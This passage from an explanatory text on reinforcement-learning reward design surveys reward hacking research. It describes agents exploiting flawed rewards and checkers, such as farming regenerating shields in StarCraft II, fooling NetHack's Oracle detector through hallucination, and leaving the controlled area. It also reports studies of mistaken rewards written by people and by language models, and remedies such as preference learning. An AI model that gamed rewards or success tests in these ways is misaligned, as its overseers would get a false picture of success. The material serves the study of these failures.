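| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The safe and unsafe proxies look similar. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted details together don't outweigh one that remains.

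Even this limited safety disappears if the agent can randomise. Suppose that, under the true reward, a policy for cooking eggs is as good as a 60% chance of following the best policy and a 40% chance of following the worst. Under the proxy, it is as good as an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst. A robot that follows the best policy with a probability of 70% and the worst with a probability of 30% then does better than the egg policy on the true reward but worse on the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The two rewards can avoid this only if they give the same percentage for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically.

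Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. A pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies the same way or one of them treats all policies as equally good. This holds even among policies that are close to optimal under the proxy. However, a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour. The cleaning robot's eight policies, one for each combination of rooms, are such a set.

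This result concerns what could happen, and the researchers call their definition arguably too strict. The definition counts every disagreement between the rewards, however small or unlikely to matter in training. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change while neglecting the dishes, even though no one expects training to produce that policy.

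*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what designers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy. By this standard, a self-driving car that chooses a slightly worse route than it could have isn't hacking its reward, as long as it still drives better than people typically do.

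### Larger networks and nine flawed rewards

Whether hacking happens in practice also depends on the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they chose a true reward and wrote one or more deliberately flawed proxies, nine in all. They trained the agents on the proxies and measured both rewards.

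The proxies had three kinds of flaw, all shared by the scrambled-egg formula. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, as the formula may have done with browning and minutes. Others replaced a quantity with a different one, as the formula did when it used lump width to represent texture. One measured the right quantity in only part of the environment, like the camera that recorded only the top of the egg.

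The researchers varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these cases, it fell suddenly because larger networks adopted a qualitatively different policy.

One such case involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short average journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and would slow to 25 to let one more car in. The average speed would be 25 if that car merged. If it stopped on the slip road, its passengers would never arrive, but the average would be higher, at (19 × 30 + 0)/20 = 28.5 metres per second.

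Other ways of making agents more capable had similar effects. In Riverraid, the agent was supposed to survive while moving smoothly, but one proxy reward penalised jerky movement too little. Training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, then kept raising the proxy while the true reward fell. Giving the traffic agent more precise control of its acceleration also lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy.

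Checking whether the proxy and the true reward are correlated does not reliably catch such flaws. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across 30 trajectories for each policy they checked, and hacking occurred even where it was strongly positive. A proxy can look reliable on an agent's current behaviour and still fail when the agent finds a new way to behave.

Stronger agents didn't always behave worse in the experiments. With four of the proxies, true reward didn't drop as the networks grew. In one Riverraid test, larger networks trained to survive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points. The insulin result depends on what counts as the true reward. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers counted this as a failure because they had chosen the expected cost of treatment as the true reward,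 but many patients would prefer the lower risk.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

### Loopholes that later agents found

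One case that Dharna and colleagues collected in 2026 comes from StarCraft II battles in which each unit has its own agent. The designers gave the agents a dense reward for reducing an enemy's health or shields. But the shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. Instead of killing these enemies, the agents let the shields recover and then attacked them again.

This is the same loop as the pacing robot's, because the reward counted damage but not recovery. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 100 of shields. Killing it at once earns 200, while draining its shields and letting them refill ten times before killing it earns 1,200. Subtracting every point the enemy recovers from the agents' reward would remove the gain. With γ = 1, the corrected reward is potential-based shaping, where the potential is the negative of the enemy's remaining health plus shields.

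Removing the shaping did not close every loophole. In early experiments without it, rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought competently. The researchers fixed this by changing the simulator's boundaries rather than the reward.

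In *Pokémon Red*, an agent can take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, so a developer, Whidden, rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar places. The program stored shrunken images of the game's screen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing screens that counted as new. The threshold was too low to distinguish a new place from movement within the same one. After Whidden raised it, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

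Even a reward for success alone depends on a correct test for success. One NetHack task asks the agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to create an additional reward for exploration, and their agent completed the task in 40% of attempts, a higher rate than any before. But it had often done so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. The game then displayed every monster as a randomly chosen creature that changed at each step. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success detected the Oracle's symbol and gave the reward.

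Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task, with the same faulty test, without discovering this. The researchers suspect that the extra reward led their agent to explore more thoroughly and so to encounter rarer features of the game.

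## How often people and language models write the wrong reward

Cases like the circling boat became well known because the behaviour was so odd, so they don't show how often competent designers write a reward that fails. Two studies from 2023 give a better idea. In one, researchers watched practitioners write rewards for a task with a known best policy. In the other, researchers checked rewards from published papers on self-driving cars.

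### Thirty practitioners in a grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward and train an agent with it. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move to a neighbouring square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

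A reward for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The obvious choice is the task metric, which is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every learning algorithm available to the participants could learn from this reward, yet 97% of participants added some form of shaping.

The researchers tested each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

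Participants could easily miss such a failure. The program moved the food and water each time someone trained a new agent, but only four of the 12 possible placements use opposite corners. Someone who trained a single agent with their final reward had a two in three chance of getting an easier placement.

### Why drinking forever paid best

Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud. Most of them (83%) described ranking the four states from best to worst and giving each a number to match. One participant, P25, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger:

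| State | P25's reward | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

The ranking sounds reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study, and the agent has just drunk. If it stays and keeps drinking, it is hungry but never thirsty, and earns 0.3 at every step. If it sets off for the food, its chance of arriving before thirst returns is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Even a trip that succeeds earns little on average:

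- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- Ten meals, the last of which leaves the agent thirsty: 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65
- Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1.0) = −9
- One drink: 0.3

The total over 29 steps is 2.65, while drinking for all 29 earns 8.7. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to drink forever, which scores zero on the task metric.

Changing the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't be enough to fix this. Drinking would then earn nothing, but a successful trip would earn −0.35 on average because of the penalties on the way back. Another participant noticed this problem in their own reward and said they were penalising hunger and thirst together too heavily. Under the plain reward, the same trip earns 10 and drinking earns 0.

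Not being thirsty is useful in this task because it allows the agent to eat, so it should count toward the value of the state. P25 put it in the reward instead, so the agent could collect that reward at every step it wasn't thirsty. The potential-based shaping described in the last section would have rewarded the agent for quenching its thirst and subtracted the same amount when it became thirsty again.

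Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. One of them, P23, warned that an agent would collect positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food. Yet P23's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and worked only when the food was close. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.5 a step. By the same arithmetic as before, a successful trip to the food averages 0.67 a step when the food is three steps away, but 0.48 when it is nine steps away.

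### Rewards that suit one algorithm

In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way test each reward with a particular learning algorithm and its settings, so they may end up with a reward that works well only with that algorithm and those settings. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly.

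They tested it by training agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranking the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. But changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, also gave a correlation of only 0.11.

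Changing the algorithm could matter even more. One reward kept an agent fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 steps with A2C. The researchers compared 107 of the participants' rewards across four algorithms, and the plain reward did best with two of the four.

Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest placements. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant, P20, abandoned a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for 138,092 steps in favour of one that kept it fed for 1,031.

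This result is weaker evidence of poor design than the 53%. The researchers counted a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 attempts, which is only four steps per attempt. Participants also had no reason to look for a reward that suited every algorithm, because their job was to train the best agent they could with an algorithm of their choice. Overfitting matters more when researchers use one reward to compare algorithms, because the comparison then favours the algorithm they used while tuning the reward.

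Hungry Thirsty is one small task. Booth and colleagues could identify the wrong rewards only because they knew the task metric and could compute the best policy. People who design rewards for driving or cooking usually have neither advantage.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues looked for similar mistakes in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They judged that 13 of the rewards included shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, and that penalty discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

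The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail, often writing to the authors for missing information. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. Eight teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

One of the researchers' tests, which needs no training, compares the returns of two trajectories. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

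The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is an extreme example. As Knox and colleagues list it, the car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for going from intact to completely wrecked. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route earns about 500 points for progress, while a parked car earns 0. The car that crashes loses at most 4 points for overlapping the pavement and the opposite lane, and practically nothing for the crash.

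Trial and error probably removed the most obvious flaws. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes as blatant as the boat's circles, and suggest that designers would have noticed such behaviour and changed the reward. Crashes are harder to interpret, because a policy may also crash when it hasn't finished learning. Most of the eight papers that used reward shaping compared policies by measures other than return, which made it hard to tell whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

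Rewarding progress is difficult even when there are no crashes. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer to use the second taxi.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still encourage reckless driving, because every real trip carries only some probability of a crash. Muslimani and colleagues use a simple example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

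0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6

With this reward, driving pays as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into the distance a car covers per crash, counting half a trip for the crash itself:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × length of a trip

In the example, one crash every 55 km is acceptable if trips are 10 km long. None of the nine driving rewards required a car to be even as safe as the researchers estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver to be. Under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would still have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The researchers also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

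The same test works for other tasks that have a safe default. Suppose the designer of the egg-cooking robot subtracts 1,000 points for a kitchen fire. With the repaired formula, a soft egg scores 68, and stirring cold egg for ten minutes scores −50. Using the hob then has a higher average score than stirring cold egg, even if the robot starts a fire in one attempt out of nine.

A designer who knows the acceptable risk can calculate the penalty from it. If success earns 10, parking earns 0 and the designer will accept one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty for a crash has to be about 1,000,000. But a penalty this large may prevent learning, because an untrained agent that crashes on half its trips will learn to park instead of driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the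 car improves.

### Language models that write rewards

A language model can write a reward as a short program in seconds, so it can try many more than a person can. Eureka, a system from 2023, turned this into an automatic search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
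2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each one.
3. The system scores each policy on the task and keeps the reward whose policy did best.
4. The language model receives a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch of revised rewards.

In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for making a simulated robot arm press a button, and all of them ran without errors. The policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. These rates were hard to predict from the code alone, so the system had to train policies to measure them.

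Policies trained with these rewards often succeed more often than policies trained with rewards written by people. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Policies trained with Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, against 74% for the dense rewards that came with the tasks. On four harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, policies succeeded more than 42% of the time with Eureka's rewards and 8% of the time with rewards that people had designed.

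But Eureka still depends on somebody's definition of success. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka found a reward that taught the humanoid to throw the package instead. The throw counted as a success because the package reached the target, and the numbers that Eureka fed back to the language model didn't show how the package got there.

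Lee and colleagues' own system, RDA, adds a model that can interpret images. It splits the instruction into smaller steps, watches videos of each policy and scores how well the policy carries out each step. In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. The model noted that the hands were barely touching the package, and changed the reward for moving it forward:

new reward = old reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

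If the left hand has a contact score of 0.6 and the right hand 0, the minimum is 0, so the humanoid gets no reward for moving the package. With an average, the score would be 0.3, and the humanoid would still be rewarded for pushing with one hand.

On the four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. But these scores came from another model that watched videos, so they may partly reflect what such models tend to rate highly. RDA also takes a lot of compute, since each candidate reward requires a full training run. It worked poorly when the rewards for different steps conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

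### High scores for strange walking

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing systems of this kind. The researchers ran six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

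REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of promising rewards and combines them, did best overall. The researchers found no other consistent differences between the methods. They also tested 30 individual design choices, such as showing the language model the simulator's code or giving it tips on writing rewards. Only four clearly helped, and these were fairly simple, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training.

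Further rounds mostly adjusted the weights of a reward without changing its structure. They also didn't bring it closer to the *reference reward*, which was supplied with the task but never shown to the language model. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance between the two rewards fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference didn't produce better policies. A good reward for training can evidently look quite different from the one a person wrote for the same task.

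The researchers then checked whether high-scoring policies did what people would want. Two of them watched 257 video clips and rated how fully the policy had completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. Their completion ratings closely tracked the benchmark scores on simple robot-arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks.

The humanoid clips came from 67 learned policies for walking or crawling. Nine of these scored above 75% of the success threshold on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the policies made the humanoid flail its limbs.

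Poor training might explain some of this. Each policy trained for 1 million steps, a tenth of what Lee and colleagues used for their humanoid. But the scripted policies from the first section, which hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, earned comparable rewards without any learning. The reference reward for walking is the product of scores for staying upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort. None of these requires the legs to alternate, so hopping can score as well as walking. Most of the methods used the reference reward to choose between candidates on these tasks, so the language model was searching for rewards that did well by a faulty measure.

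Some failures are also hard to see. In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Video doesn't show force, so neither a person nor a model watching it can reliably detect this. The model that judged videos was also least accurate on the policies with the highest scores.

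Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). The humanoid results cover only two tasks, but other people would probably also consider backward hopping a bad way to walk.

These results can't be compared directly with the 53% error rate for people in Hungry Thirsty, because the researchers rated trained policies instead of computing the best policy under each reward. But the results suggest that language models mainly speed up trial and error. Someone still has to write a sound measure of success to guide the search, which is much the same problem as writing the reward.

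### Checking a reward against human rankings

A designer can look for mistakes before training by asking people to rank some trajectories and checking whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures this agreement. If there are no ties, it is:

coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the reward ranks every pair the same way the person does, and −1 means that it ranks every pair the opposite way. The full formula also adjusts for ties.

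In the driving example, consider four options: a successful trip (return 10), a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash (4), staying parked (0), and a certain crash (−50). A person would probably rather stay parked than take the gamble, but would agree with the rest of the order. Five of the six pairs then match, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because of the one mismatch, the reward favours a car that crashes on about one trip in ten over a car that stays parked. The coefficient counts all mismatches equally, so a designer also needs to check which pairs mismatch.

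Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by having 11 practitioners choose between two rewards at a time for Hungry Thirsty. When the practitioners saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, 65% of their picks were the reward that trained better policies. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, 93% were. But the ranking came from the task metric, so it was more reliable than the expert rankings most designers will have.

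Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, made the test more realistic. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert, comparing trajectories in pairs and choosing the better one in each. All 11 practitioners could see the return their current weights gave each trajectory, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

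With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was also still tedious: practitioners with the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. The researchers therefore trained a reward model directly on the expert's choices, an approach described in the next section.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Another remedy is to assume that the written reward will be wrong somewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) gives the example of a car whose designer wrote the reward with clear weather in mind and never specified that it should slow down on wet roads,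 an omission the car shouldn't take to mean that wet roads don't matter.

The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

The number β represents how reliably the designer chooses well. The robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each one is, given the reward the designer wrote.

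Suppose the designer of the room-crossing robot tests it in a room with a table but no people, and writes a reward that penalises hitting the table. The robot responds by going round, which has a true return of 3. Without the penalty, it would have driven straight through. That would have a true return of 5 if the table is light and harmless to push, or −10 if hitting it does damage. If these were the only two rewards the designer could have written and β = 1, the probability of writing the penalty is:

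if hitting the table is harmless: e³ / (e³ + e⁵) = 0.12

if hitting the table does damage: e³ / (e³ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.00

If the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely, it should now be 89% sure that hitting the table does damage.

The written reward has no term for people either, but this gives the robot no evidence about whether hitting a person matters. Nobody was in the training room, so the robot's behaviour there has the same true return either way. If the robot started out 50% sure that hitting a person carries a penalty of 100, it is still 50% sure. The expected penalty is 50, so it should go round anyone it meets. A robot that took the written reward literally would assign the collision no penalty.

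This works only if the robot can recognise people and its list of possible rewards includes some that penalise hitting them. A cautious robot might also avoid new things that are harmless. The method also relies on the written reward working well in training, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many of their participants' rewards worked in some placements and failed in others. But five of the 30 rewards failed in the easiest placements, and using the method on them there would have led to the wrong conclusions.

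Ratner and colleagues use the same idea to make rewards easier to write. Designers often find that a change which fixes the behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. With this method, designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the program searches for a true reward that would explain all of them. In tests on a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51% less time this way than when they wrote a single reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 70% smaller.

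In the grid-world study, the researchers showed participants the right path and asked them to adjust sliders until the agent followed it, so participants didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. Otherwise, the two approaches performed about equally well.

### Asking about aims and trade-offs

The remaining remedies try to improve the reward before training. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of driving in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights for quantities with different units. Some prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, which is used to weigh small reductions in the risk of death. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, would need new estimates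 of what people would pay to avoid them.

Shi and Knox's August 2026 procedure, which starts from a designer's aims and ends with questions about trade-offs, also tries to prevent double counting. For example, a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice. To avoid this, the designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which. If collisions and ordinary wear are the only causes of repair bills, a reward that includes collisions and wear can leave out the bills. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything the designer cares about.

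The questions about trade-offs use hypothetical pairs of outcomes, so people can judge whether a shorter journey is worth a higher risk of a crash without any real crashes. If each answer halves the range of possible weights, ten answers leave about a thousandth of it.

The questions could have helped P25, who might have been asked to choose between 29 steps of drinking and a trip that included ten meals. But the procedure also assumes that people answer consistently and that the designer knows what causes what. Shi and Knox report no experiments with designers or trained agents.

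## Judging behaviour instead of scoring it

The remedies in the last section all rely on a hand-written formula. A network can instead learn the reward from people's judgments. A person watches the agent and says, several hundred times, which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these *preference comparisons*, and its output serves as the agent's reward.

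### What a judge doesn't need to know

A designer has to write a reward before seeing any behaviour, so the reward can permit behaviour that anyone watching could reject. The standard reward for a walking humanoid, for example, doesn't rule out hopping backwards. A person judging behaviour also doesn't have to define anything in terms of sensors. They can say that one pan of egg looks better than another without specifying how wide a piece must be to count as a lump or what shade counts as brown.

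The judge needn't know how to do the task either. A diner can reject a burnt egg without knowing whether the hob was too hot or the stirring too slow. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. A teacher who labels actions has to know which of them lead to success, a problem known as *credit assignment*, whereas a judge of outcomes can leave that problem to the learning algorithm.

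Judging behaviour isn't always easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it, though they expect checking to be easier if the agent also has to explain its answer. The difficulty also depends on how much the judge sees. Someone who has to judge moves 40 to 45 of a Go game without seeing the rest needs much of the skill it takes to play them.

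### Ratings and rankings

Early systems of this kind used ratings. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a trainer watches the agent and rates its actions with numbers. The agent learns to predict these ratings and takes the action it predicts will be rated highest. In Tetris, it learned to clear more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. The agent considers only the next rating, so the trainer has to account for each move's later effects, which makes the ratings closer to values than to rewards.

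Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used rankings instead of ratings. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against other policies. A program uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to choose the next policy to demonstrate. Their next paper, *APRIL* (2012), gives swarm robotics as a case where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour. An expert who knows what shape a swarm should form may not know how each robot should move, but can still rank two attempts.

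Ranking whole trajectories is slow. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach in 2017 but used short clips, and they estimate that each judgment would have taken a person about ten times as long with whole trajectories.

### Fitting a reward to choices

Their method repeats four steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
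2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
4. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far, and the agent continues with the updated rewards.

To train the reward model on choices, the researchers needed a rule that connects rewards to choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Then:

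P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 50% if the sums are equal, 73% if clip 1's sum is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for Go moves. At 88%, the loss is 0.13 if the person chooses clip 1 and 2.13 if they choose clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the model much more than an expected one. Each answer applies to a whole clip, so the model has to learn from many clips which moments affected the choices.

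People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. If clip 1 scores 10 higher than clip 2, the formula gives clip 2 a probability of being chosen of about 1 in 22,000, and one mistaken press adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Clip 2 then has a probability of at least 5%, and the same mistake adds only 3.

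The researchers also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. The program showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. This was meant to make each answer more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained directly on the true reward. Contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each. The researchers ran each task only once with human comparisons. Training was less stable with learned rewards.

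Simulators often end an attempt when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn something about the goal from this even without a reward. To remove such clues, Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

On one task, human judgments did better than simulated judgments based on the true reward. The researchers had told people to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, and this guided learning well. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

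The main aim was to teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The agent meanwhile practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward that its researchers wrote by hand in two hours:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

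This reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. The formula rewards spinning backwards, especially high off the ground, but has no term for landing well. A person comparing clips can take the landing into account without having to write a term for it. This evidence comes from only one task, though, and the people who judged the clips had also designed the method.

Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each game. In Q*bert, the agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated judgments improved but never matched agents trained on the score. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on people's judgments did better than agents trained on the score with the same learning algorithm. An agent that acts at random seldom overtakes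 another car, so it rarely earns points, but people shaped the reward by favouring any progress towards overtaking.

### Why people compare more consistently than they score

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Someone who gives a clip 7 out of 10 has to remember what a 7 looked like an hour earlier, when the agent could barely stand. Someone comparing two clips can see both and doesn't need a fixed scale. The omelette tasters in an earlier section had the same difficulty with scores, and it helped that they could revise their scores.

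Comparisons can also be easier for a network to learn from. In a separate test on the simulated robots, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip. It did much worse than a model trained on comparisons. The researchers think this is because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

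Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which this was no longer true.

A comparison shows which option is better but not by how much, and the size of the difference can change the right decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) gives an example that also works for eggs. Suppose a safe recipe always makes a dull egg, worth 0, while a risky one makes a perfect egg half the time and a burnt egg, worth −10, the other half. If a perfect egg is worth 9, the safe recipe is better on average, but if it is worth 11, the risky one is. In both cases, everyone ranks the finished eggs in the same order, with perfect first, dull second and burnt last.

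The Bradley-Terry formula estimates how much better one option is than another from how often people choose each. It assumes that people sometimes choose the worse option, and do so more often when the two are closer in value. If everyone always prefers the perfect egg to the dull one, the answers set no upper limit on how much better the perfect egg is.

The formula also treats disagreement between people as if it were a weak preference. If 60% of a household always prefers runny eggs and 40% always prefers firm ones, the best fit gives runny eggs a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A robot that maximises this reward will make runny eggs every time, even though 40% of the household always prefers firm ones.

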